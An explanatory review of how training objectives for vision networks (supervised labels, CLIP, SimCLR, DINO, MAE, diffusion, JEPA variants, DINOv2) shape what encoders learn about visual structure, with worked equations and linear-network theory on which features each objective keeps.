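# What prediction-based training objectives teach neural networks about visual structure

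## Training objectives and the representations they act on

Neural networks that process images and video learn by making predictions. For each training image, the network produces an output, and a function called the objective, or loss, scores that output against a target. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. The target may be a label written by a person, a caption, the pixels of a region cut out of the image, noise added to the image, or the output of another network. In supervised learning, people provide the targets, while in self-supervised learning they are derived from the images themselves.

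After training, engineers usually keep only the encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors of numbers. Those vectors are the image's representation, and other programs use them to sort photographs, estimate distances or plan a robot arm's movements.

Encoders learn information about visual structure even though none of the common objectives explicitly specifies edges or objects. How much they learn about each kind of structure depends partly on the target. Visual structure covers edges (abrupt changes in brightness or colour), texture (fine repeating pattern, such as fur or brick), shape (outline and the arrangement of parts), object grouping (which regions belong to one thing), depth (how far each surface is from the camera) and motion (how things change position between frames). Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose common version has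 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images.

### From pixels to patch tokens

Most of these models are vision transformers. The transformer had mainly been used for language until Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave it squares of an image instead of words.

Cutting an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches, or 196 for the usual 224 by 224 image and 16-pixel patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and a learned matrix maps them to a vector whose length stays the same throughout the network. That length is 1,024 in the Large model and 768 in the Base model, where it equals the number of values in a patch only by coincidence. The network adds a different position vector at each location. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front to collect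 a summary of the image, so 197 vectors enter the first layer. Patches of 8 pixels would raise this to 785 and require much more computation, because every vector interacts with every other.

Each layer first applies self-attention, which adds to every vector a weighted mixture of all the vectors, with weights that depend on how well they match. A small network then processes each vector separately. The Base model has 12 such layers. Layer by layer, a vector that started as a description of 256 pixels picks up information from the rest of the image. The vector at a patch's position is called that patch's token, and it is where one would look for information about that spot, such as whether it lies on a boundary or how far away its surface is.

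At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn even which patches are adjacent from the training objective. Convolutional networks such as ResNet, the older standard, have adjacency built into every layer.

Video models divide their input into tokens the same way, with time as a third dimension. According to *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024), the video model V-JEPA takes 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square, giving 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens per clip.

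### How a score changes the encoder

Take a toy classifier with three classes. The encoder turns an image into a vector $h$, and the classifier has one vector $w_k$ for each class. The score of a class, its logit, is the dot product $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log 0.665$, about 0.41. The gradient measures how the loss changes as each logit rises slightly. It equals the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability itself for every other class, which gives −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090 in this example.

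Since each logit depends on $h$ through a class vector, the chain rule gives the gradient on the representation as $-0.335\,w_1 + 0.245\,w_2 + 0.090\,w_3$. Training steps against the gradient, so it moves $h$ in the direction

$$0.335\,w_1 - 0.245\,w_2 - 0.090\,w_3 = 0.245\,(w_1 - w_2) + 0.090\,(w_1 - w_3).$$

The representation moves towards the vector of the correct class and away from the other two, most strongly from that of the wrong class with the higher probability. The right-hand form shows that the update depends only on the differences between class vectors. If the three vectors are at right angles and have length 1, a full step of this size changes the logits to 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090, and the probability of the correct class rises to 0.77.

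The encoder computes $h$, so the chain rule carries the gradient back through all its layers to adjust the weights that produced $h$. The same weights process every image, so a change that helps with one photograph of a fox also alters the representations of all the other images in the dataset. The changes that last are those that lower the loss across many images. The gradient's pull on $h$ also weakens as the prediction improves (at a probability of 0.99, only 0.01 of it remains), which is one reason that different objectives leave different information in the representation.

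### Labels, captions and views

Supervised training is the toy example with more classes. For an image with label $y$ the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h)}.$$

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformer this way on ImageNet and on larger datasets, the largest of which was a Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

Labels rule out collapse, the useless solution in which every image gets the same representation. The network would then assign the same class probabilities to a cat and a lorry, and with 1,000 equally common classes the loss could never fall below $\log 1000$, about 6.9. Labels do permit a milder form of collapse. In *Lifelong Representations*, a survey of self-supervised training on changing data, Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) describe how representations of images in the same class tend to converge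 on a single point during supervised training, losing the differences between them.

CLIP replaces the label with a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. In a batch of $N$ pairs, the model has to pick out which caption belongs to which image. Write $f_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $t_i$ for the vector of its caption, and sim for cosine similarity. *VeCLIP* (2023), a later paper on improving the captions, writes out the image side of the loss in essentially this form:

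$$L_I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_i, t_k)/\tau)}$$

The text-side loss swaps the roles of images and captions, and the final loss averages the two. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates correct matches from close but incorrect ones, and CLIP learns it along with the weights. The structure is the same as the toy classifier's, but caption vectors replace the class vectors, and the classes change at every step. Radford and colleagues' batch size gives 32,768 classes. *Generative Models* (2026) makes the same connection for the trained model, where the text vectors of category names act as fixed classification weights. Collapse again fails because, if all images had the same vector, the average loss could not drop below $\log 32768$, about 10.4.

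Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict each caption's exact words. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a model that predicted only which words occurred, in any order. Matching whole captions to images made learning another four times faster. All three objectives used the same text, so how an objective uses its target matters as well as what the target is.

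SimCLR needs no text. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, make two views of every image by augmentation, meaning random changes: a crop resized to full size, a distortion of the colours, a blur. The network has to find the partner of each view among all the other views in the batch. With $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the vectors of two views of one image,

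$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

A batch of 8,192 images yields 16,382 wrong answers for each right one. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient, which has the same form as in the toy example. It pulls a view towards its partner in proportion to one minus the partner's probability, and pushes it away from every other view in proportion to that view's probability. The pushes prevent collapse. The loss acts on $z$, the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder. The researchers discard this network and keep the encoder's own output, which affects every later measurement on the model.

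The augmentations largely define the task. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. A network trained with cropping alone could therefore match crops by colour and learn little else. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. When they raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the encoder's output rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

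DINO also makes views of one image agree, but without any wrong answers to push away from. Methods of this general kind, SimCLR included, go by the name of joint embedding. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, use two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each turns a view into a probability distribution over $K$ outputs that have no preassigned meaning, and the student has to match the teacher's distribution for a different view of the same image:

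$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(k)}(x)\, \log P_s^{(k)}(x')$$

The teacher processes only two large crops, while the student also gets several small ones, so the student must learn to produce the same output from a small part of an image as the teacher does from most of it. Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ at 0.996 or above. Distillation ordinarily means training one network to imitate another that already exists, and this scheme is called self-distillation because the teacher is built from the student.

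That formula allows collapse, since the loss is zero if both networks put all their probability on the same output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent this with two adjustments to the teacher. Centring subtracts the running mean of its outputs, which stops any single output from dominating. Sharpening uses a low softmax temperature, which keeps the distribution from becoming uniform. Either adjustment alone would cause collapse, because centring drives the outputs towards uniform and sharpening drives them towards a single spike, but together they balance. The slow average matters too, because training failed to converge when the researchers copied the student's weights directly into the teacher.

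### Pixels and noise as targets

The masked autoencoder, MAE, predicts the image itself. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, remove a random 75% of the patches and pass only the rest, 49 of 196, through the encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, then fills in the pixels. With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder, $x_v$ for the visible patches and $x_m$ for the missing ones, *Efficient Masked Autoencoders with Self-Consistency* (2023) gives the loss as

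$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_v)) - x_m \rVert^2,$$

the squared error on the missing pixels alone. He and colleagues chose the high ratio because neighbouring patches are so alike that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. They discard the decoder after training. Collapse is hardly a danger, because the target consists of real pixels that differ from image to image, and a constant representation could not help to predict them.

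Next-patch prediction applies the method of language models to images. The patches go in a fixed order, usually row by row, and the network predicts each from those before it:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If a model that predicts patches in sequence assumes Gaussian errors with fixed variance, its training loss reduces to squared error on the pixels, as in MAE. The context available for each prediction differs from MAE's, because the first patch has none and the last has nearly the whole image. Image GPT, an early model of this type, predicted single pixels instead of patches and had to reduce the image's size and range of colours to keep the sequence manageable. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that its best accuracy on ImageNet was 72%.

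Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion that varies from example to example, $x_a = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$, and the network $\hat\varepsilon$ estimates the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\varepsilon(x_a, a) - \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

Estimating the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, since the two add up to the input. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, applies this loss to a compressed code of the image and takes the caption as a further input. Kaiming He and colleagues describe MAE as a form of denoising too, with the deletion of patches as its noise, so the two methods are closely related. Unlike MAE, a diffusion model has no separate encoder to keep after training. Anyone who wants a representation from it has to choose which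 layer and noise level to read it at, and the choice can affect the result.

### Predicting representations

Latent prediction hides part of the input, as MAE does, and predicts the representation of the hidden part. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) distinguishes it from joint embedding because it predicts in one direction, from the visible part to the hidden part, while joint embedding compares two views symmetrically.

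I-JEPA is the standard example for still images. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), a target encoder processes the complete image, and the training procedure picks four blocks of its output, each covering 15 to 20% of the image. A second encoder gets one large block of the same image, minus any overlap with the targets. From this context a small predictor network, told only the positions of the missing patches, estimates the target encoder's vectors. With $B_i$ for the patches in block $i$,

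$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat s_j - s_j \rVert_2^2.$$

The target encoder processes the whole image before anything is cut away, so each target vector contains context from outside its own block. Training uses no colour distortions or pairs of views.

V-JEPA does the same for video. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced it, and Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, scaled it up to more than a million hours of video and a billion weights. Their loss is

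$$L = \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar E(y)) \rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ the full clip, $\Delta$ the positions of the gaps, $P$ the predictor, $E$ the encoder and $\bar E$ its running average. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the target as a constant. Assran and colleagues argue that such a model can leave out what nobody could predict, like the position of each leaf on a tree, and keep what follows from the scene, like the path of a moving object. A pixel loss charges for both.

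Collapse is a risk here. If the encoder gave every clip the same vector and the predictor repeated it, the loss would be exactly zero. Stop-gradient and the running average make training unlikely to reach this solution, but they do not eliminate it. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) object to this on principle and compare the search for safeguards to Whac-A-Mole. Their method drops the teacher and the stop-gradient, and adds a penalty that pushes the dataset's vectors into a round cloud with equal spread in every direction, which is impossible if all the vectors are identical. With a large vision transformer, they reach 79% on ImageNet using a linear classifier, almost the same as the 79.3% in the I-JEPA paper for a network of that size. The two training runs were not matched, but the results suggest that latent prediction does not depend on the teacher.

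### DINOv2 and where it belongs

DINOv2 has become a standard source of general-purpose image representations, and it is easy to misfile. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, add two losses together. One is DINO's, on the class token. The other, from a method named iBOT, masks some of the student's patches, leaves the teacher's image whole, and trains the student to match the teacher's output at each masked position:

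$$L_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i} p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

Another term, KoLeo, grows without limit as the vectors of any two images in a batch approach each other, so it directly penalizes collapse.

DINOv2 and MAE both mask patches, so a result in which DINOv2 outperforms MAE is not evidence against masking. MAE predicts the missing pixels, while DINOv2 predicts another network's representation of the missing patches. The target of DINOv2's patch-level objective is therefore more like I-JEPA's than MAE's.

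| Objective | Named model | Hidden from the network | What it predicts | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cross-entropy | Vision transformer | The label | The label | Images with different labels need different outputs |
| Image-text contrast | CLIP | Which caption goes with the image | The right caption in the batch | The wrong captions |
| Contrast between views | SimCLR | Which view is the partner | The right view in the batch | The other images |
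| Self-distillation | DINO | The teacher's crop | The teacher's output for that crop | Centring, sharpening, slow-moving teacher |
| Masked reconstruction | MAE | 75% of patches | Their pixels | Targets are real pixels |
| Next-patch prediction | Image GPT (single pixels) | Everything later in the order | The next patch or pixel | Targets are real pixels |
| Denoising | Stable Diffusion | The clean image | The added noise | Targets are the sampled noise |
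| Latent prediction | I-JEPA, V-JEPA | Blocks of the image or clip | Their representations | Stop-gradient, slow-moving target encoder |
| Self-distillation with masking | DINOv2 | The teacher's crop; some patches | The teacher's outputs for both | Centring, slow-moving teacher, KoLeo term |

### Reading a representation, and two cautions

The usual way to find out what an encoder has learned is to freeze its weights and train a probe on its output. A probe is a small classifier or regressor for one property, such as object class or distance from the camera. The simplest trained probe is a linear fit. With the representations of many images as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and the property as a list $y$, it finds the weights $\beta$ that minimise $\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert^2$, usually plus a small penalty on large weights. A nearest-neighbour probe needs no training. It looks up the most similar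 stored images (Caron and colleagues settled on 20) and takes a vote among their labels. Assran and colleagues use a four-layer network with attention, which can combine information across tokens and so extract more, though the probe itself may compute some of what is attributed to the encoder.

How good a representation looks can depend on the test. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of MAE's decoder from one block to eight. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning, where training continues on the whole encoder, barely changed (84.8% against 84.9%). They attribute the lower linear-probe accuracy to the encoder's last layers, which have to specialise in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is shallow. The encoder presumably held the information about object class in both cases, but with a shallow decoder less of it was in a form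 that a linear probe could use.

Comparisons between well-known models are limited evidence of what an objective teaches, because the models differ in much more than their objective. Kaiming He and colleagues trained MAE on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion weights, on 142 million images, and produced its smaller versions by training them to imitate the largest one. They chose those images by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing curated collections, including ImageNet, so human judgments about which categories matter influenced the data even though the loss used no labels. CLIP's training set contained 400 million image-text pairs, and SimCLR used a convolutional network. If DINOv2 estimates depth better than MAE does, the cause may be its training target, its roughly hundredfold larger dataset, or both.

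A network also need not use the information a probe can read from its representation. The toy classifier's three class vectors span at most three dimensions of $h$. If $h$ has 768 dimensions, at least 765 have no effect on the classifier's answer, yet a probe could read depth or texture from them with perfect accuracy. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the class vectors could span the whole space, so the geometry alone can't show whether the classifier uses a signal. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing the signal and checking whether the output changes. The candidate signal may come from a probe, a single unit, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few learned features.

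## What theory says each objective keeps and discards

An encoder can discard a difference between two images without raising the loss if that difference never changes the best available prediction. For several objectives, researchers have worked out which differences can be discarded and which of the others networks learn first. Most of the exact results are for linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Linear networks are poor vision systems, but their best solutions have formulas, so researchers can compare two objectives with everything else held equal.

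### The conditional mean

Suppose a network predicts a hidden pixel $y$ from the visible part of the image, $x$, and training scores it by squared error. For any prediction $g(x)$, the expected error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]-g(x)\big)^2$$

The network cannot change the variance term. The other term is zero when $g(x)$ equals the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, which is the average value of the pixel over all images with the same visible part. No network can achieve a lower expected loss than this.

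If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs in the data. Its expected error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always guessing black. If a cue in the visible part of the image raises the chance of white to 80%, the best prediction becomes 0.8 and the expected error falls to 0.16, so training favours an encoder that keeps the cue. A cue that leaves the mean at 0.5 does not lower the error, so the encoder can discard it.

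Some cues of that kind look informative to a person. If the mask covers striped cloth and nothing visible fixes where the stripes fall, the conditional mean is an even grey, the same as for plain grey cloth. Squared error then gives the encoder no reward for distinguishing the two. If the visible patches do fix the position of the stripes, the mean is striped and the encoder has to represent the pattern. What the encoder learns from a pixel loss therefore depends on the mask as well as the images.

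The same reasoning applies to other objectives, with small changes. A diffusion model's ideal output is the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced its input. V-JEPA uses absolute error, so its ideal prediction is the median instead of the mean. Under cross-entropy, the ideal output is the probability of each class given the image, so a classifier's encoder needs only the information that changes those probabilities. CLIP's encoder needs only the information that changes the relative probabilities of the captions in a batch.

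None of this depends on linearity. The argument establishes what information is enough to reach the lowest loss, but an encoder may carry more. It also doesn't establish which useful information an encoder keeps first when it has too few dimensions or too little training to carry all of it.

### Variance comes first in reconstruction

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, derive the priorities for a linear network that compresses each image to $K$ numbers. A single encoder $V$ feeds both a classifier $W$ and a decoder $Z$:

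$$L = \lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $X$ are images and those of $Y$ are their labels. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ordinary least squares on the labels. As $\lambda$ grows, the best encoder moves continuously towards principal component analysis, which keeps the $K$ directions in pixel space along which the images vary most.

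Suppose images vary in only two independent ways: the brightness of the background, with variance 100, and a small mark that determines the class, with variance 1. An encoder with $K = 1$ can keep the background and leave a reconstruction error of 1, or keep the mark and leave an error of 100. Minimizing reconstruction error keeps the background, so a classifier on top of that encoder does no better than chance. With $K = 2$, the encoder can keep both.

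In general, $\lambda$ makes no difference only if the $K$ leading directions of variation in the pixels are also the $K$ leading directions in the labels. Balestriero and LeCun never found this in practice, so they measure the degree of agreement:

$$\mathrm{alignment}(k) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y\, P_{1:k} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\, P \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $Y^\top Y$ is a table of how similar the labels of each pair of images are. The columns of $P$ are the eigenvectors of the matching table for pixels, $X^\top X$, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the label structure that the top $k$ directions of pixel variation capture. For images without a background, alignment was already high when $k$ was a fifth of the input dimension. It was lower for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, than for CIFAR-10, a set of very small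 photographs in ten classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and more varied photographs, alignment rose only in proportion to $k$, so an alignment of 1 required keeping every dimension.

They then projected every training and test image in TinyImageNet onto a subset of the principal directions before training a small convolutional network. The network reached 45% accuracy with the top subspace, which holds 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with a bottom subspace that holds only 20%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the subspaces overlap. The bottom subspace also gave higher accuracy on other datasets, except those whose images had no background.

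The word "uninformative" in the title overstates this experiment's result. The top subspace contains a good deal of information about the class, since accuracy was 45% and guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. The classifier also learned from filtered pixels rather than an autoencoder's representation. Still, the experiment shows that the variance along a direction is a poor guide to its value for recognition, and variance alone determines which directions a linear autoencoder keeps.

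Gradient descent also fits the high-variance directions first and approaches the low-variance ones exponentially more slowly. Balestriero and LeCun saw this order in nonlinear autoencoders, both convolutional and fully connected, when they projected the reconstructions onto the principal directions during training. They use this order to explain why MAE's accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. Their proof only partly covers nonlinear networks. For a high-capacity encoder, the linear analysis holds at the start of training with any decoder, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. MAE's decoder is a transformer, so the proof covers only the start of its training.

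Their last experiment shows that low reconstruction error doesn't determine how well a representation supports classification. They trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One network in each pair learned from reconstruction alone, and the other also had a classifier attached to the same representation. Networks with the same reconstruction error on both training and test images ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. Good representations are therefore compatible with accurate reconstruction, but the better networks learned from labels, so the experiment is no evidence that training on pixels alone would find such representations. Work on more recent pixel-trained models has tested whether it does.

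### What masking changes

Corrupting the input can change the order of priority, but some corruptions leave it unchanged. In a linear denoiser, a direction with variance $v$ across images and added noise of variance $a$ has the score $v^2/(v+a)$, and the encoder keeps the directions with the highest scores. Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, and the score rises with $v$ for any $a$, so the encoder keeps the same directions as it would without noise. In the background-and-mark example, noise of variance 10 gives scores of 90.9 and 0.09, so the background still scores higher. Balestriero and LeCun use this result to prove that additive Gaussian noise cannot help a linear model on any supervised task. Diffusion models also train on Gaussian noise, but they are strongly nonlinear, and the proof does not extend to them.

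Masking changes which features take priority. MAE's loss covers only the missing patches, so learning a feature that occurs in a single patch doesn't reduce the loss, however large the feature's variance. When that patch is visible, the loss doesn't cover it, and when it is hidden, nothing visible predicts the feature. A weaker feature that recurs in several patches does reduce the loss, because the visible copies help to fill in the hidden one. For linear models, *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) finds that masked autoencoders select features that are present redundantly across patches, while plain autoencoders select those that explain the most variance.

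In a simple experiment in the same paper, the masked encoder prioritized pixels at patch boundaries, which are next to pixels the decoder may have to predict. In linear models with 128 dimensions trained on CIFAR-10, raising the masking ratio made each reconstructed pixel depend on a wider area of the image. This fits the high masking ratio He and colleagues chose for MAE.

Masking improves the alignment on some datasets but can worsen it on others. Balestriero and LeCun computed the alignment for linear models with masks of one pixel, 2 by 2 and 4 by 4, and with 0 to 99% of the image missing. On CIFAR-100, where alignment was poor, masking improved it, especially for encoders with few dimensions. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where alignment was already strong, every mask larger than one pixel made it worse. The best mask size also varied with the dataset. Their formula can be used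 to predict that a corruption will have no effect, but predicting whether an effect will be beneficial requires labels.

### Magnitude against consistency

Joint embedding has no decoder, but it too can be compared with reconstruction in a linear setting. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, using the same images and augmentations for both objectives. Their reconstruction model is trained to restore the original image from an augmented one. Their joint-embedding model minimises the squared distance between its outputs for two augmented views. Its $k$ outputs must have unit size and be uncorrelated, which prevents collapse.

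Write $C$ for the covariance of the images and $\Sigma$ for the covariance that augmentation adds. For joint embedding, let $S$ be the average of $\tau(x)\tau(x)^\top$ over all augmented views $\tau(x)$, and $G$ the same quantity computed from each image's average view. The best encoders are

$$E^\star = T\,P_k^\top (C+\Sigma)^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^\star = U\,Q_k^\top S^{-1/2}.$$

For reconstruction, $P_k$ holds the $k$ leading right singular vectors of $C(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$. For joint embedding, $Q_k$ holds the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $S^{-1/2} G S^{-1/2}$. Many encoders achieve the same loss because $T$ can be any invertible matrix and $U$ can be any rotation.

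The contrast becomes plain when the components of the data do not mix. If a component has variance $v$ across images and augmentation adds variance $a$ to it, the two encoders rank it by

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}.$$

Multiplying $v$ and $a$ by 100 raises the reconstruction score tenfold but does not change the joint-embedding score. A decoder must reproduce each component at its full size, so large components dominate the error. The joint-embedding model can rescale every component to unit size before it compares views, so its score depends only on consistency, which is the fraction of the variation among augmented views that comes from the image rather than the augmentation.

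Van Assel and colleagues then split the data into signal components, which matter for the later task, and noise components, which do not. They let the augmentation imitate the noise, adding variance of $\alpha^2$ times each noise component's own variance. An encoder ignores the noise if its weakest signal component outscores its strongest noise component. With unlimited data, and with $u_j$ for the variance of noise component $j$ and $a_j$ for any other augmentation variance on it, reconstruction needs

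$$\alpha^2 > \max_j \left( \frac{u_j}{\eta^2} - \frac{a_j}{u_j} - 1 \right), \qquad \eta = \min_i \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{v_i+a_i}},$$

and joint embedding needs

$$\alpha^2 > \max_j \left( \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{a_j}{u_j} \right), \qquad \delta = \min_i \frac{v_i}{v_i+a_i}.$$

The minima are over the signal components. The reconstruction threshold depends directly on the size of the noise through $u_j/\eta^2$, while $u_j$ appears in the joint-embedding threshold only in a ratio.

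Suppose there is one signal component with variance 4 and augmentation variance 1, and one noise component whose only augmentation is the imitation. Then $\delta = 4/5 = 0.8$ and $\eta^2 = 16/5 = 3.2$. If the noise has variance 2, joint embedding needs $\alpha^2$ above 0.25, while reconstruction needs no imitation because $2/3.2 - 1$ is negative. If the noise has variance 16, the threshold for joint embedding is still 0.25, but the threshold for reconstruction rises to $16/3.2 - 1 = 4$. An encoder with room for one component keeps whichever scores higher, so the scores for several settings show when each objective leads it to keep the noise.

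| Noise variance | $\alpha^2$ | Reconstruction: signal, noise | Joint embedding: signal, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.79, 1.41 | 0.80, 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.79, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.79, 4.00 | 0.80, 1.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.79, 2.83 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.79, 1.63 | 0.80, 0.17 |

When the noise is weak and the augmentations don't imitate it, reconstruction keeps the signal, while joint embedding keeps the noise. Joint embedding scores components by their consistency between views, so a component that augmentation never changes scores 1, however faint or useless it is. Colour behaves this way in SimCLR when cropping is the only augmentation, and distorting the colours lowers its score. When the noise is strong, joint embedding has the advantage. In this example, the two objectives' thresholds cross when the noise variance reaches 4, which is also the variance of the signal.

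More data does not make up for a poor choice of augmentation under either objective, though it does in supervised learning. A linear classifier trained on unlimited examples learns to ignore the noise regardless of augmentation, because its training data include many images with the same label and different noise.

The analyst decides which parts of an image are signal and which are noise, and neither loss defines that division. Van Assel and colleagues treat image backgrounds as irrelevant, which makes sense for naming the main object but not for estimating the layout of a room, which depends largely on the background. Their result therefore favours joint embedding for tasks that don't require the large components of an image, and other tasks could favour the other objective.

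Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks by corrupting images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and measuring linear-probe accuracy for MAE, DINO and BYOL, an earlier student-teacher method. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the relative drop in accuracy was 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, averaged over pixelation, Gaussian noise and zoom blur. On pixelated images, for example, MAE's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%.

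The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the comparison mixes architectures, since MAE and DINO were vision transformers and BYOL was a ResNet. Comparing only MAE and DINO is cleaner, but the usual DINO recipe includes blurred and recoloured views and MAE's does not, so DINO's augmentations already resemble some of the corruptions. According to the theory, this should help DINO, so it is uncertain how much the objective itself contributes. Linear probes also tend to understate what MAE's encoder has learned.

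### What latent prediction learns first

When the target is a pixel, the variance term in the squared-error formula adds a fixed amount to the loss. In latent prediction, a representation that omits an unpredictable detail also removes it from the target, which eliminates its contribution to the loss. Stop-gradient complicates this because training cannot lower the loss by changing the target directly. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) solve a simplified case in which they can follow the training from start to finish.

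Their encoder is a stack of $L$ linear layers, followed by one more linear layer that makes the prediction. The input $x$ and target $y$ are related views, such as consecutive frames. Two numbers describe each feature. Its covariance $c$ between $x$ and $y$ is large if the feature is strong and persists. Its regression coefficient is $\rho = c/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance in the input. It is near 1 if the value in one view predicts the value in the other well, and near 0 if most of the variation is noise. From small starting weights, the encoder's response $w$ to a feature changes as

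$$\text{reconstruction: } \dot w = c\,w^{2-1/L} - \frac{c}{\rho}\,w^3 \qquad\quad \text{latent prediction: } \dot w = c\,w^{3-1/L} - \frac{c}{\rho}\,w^3.$$

The equations differ in a single exponent. Setting each equation to zero gives the response at the end of training, which is $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction and $\rho^{L}$ for latent prediction.

In an example video, two patterns flicker, each with a correlation of 0.95 from one frame to the next. The bright pattern has variance 4 and noise of variance 4, while the faint one has variance 1 and noise of variance 0.05. Littwin and colleagues' formulas give $c = 3.8$ and $\rho = 0.475$ for the bright pattern, and $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.905$ for the faint one. With five layers, reconstruction ends with responses of 0.54 to the bright pattern and 0.92 to the faint one. Latent prediction ends with 0.02 and 0.61, so it discards nearly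 all of the bright pattern even though that pattern is stronger.

The objectives also learn features in different orders. Reconstruction learns features with the same covariance at almost the same time, regardless of their noise. Among such features, latent prediction learns those with higher $\rho$ earlier, and the gap widens with depth. In a simulation where the features with the highest covariance had the lowest $\rho$, reconstruction learned them in order of covariance and latent prediction learned them in the reverse order. Stopping training early could therefore leave the two encoders with few features in common. The effect depends on depth, and with one layer, latent prediction follows the same path as an infinitely deep reconstruction model.

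Littwin and colleagues acknowledge that both the network and the data are much simpler than real ones. The proof also requires that each feature in $x$ predicts only the same feature in $y$, and they expect real data to depart substantially from this. Simulations with ordinary random starting weights gave the same pattern, but those networks were linear too. They also point out a drawback of the preference for predictable features. A watermark that never moves within a clip has a $\rho$ near 1 and would score very well, though few tasks need it.

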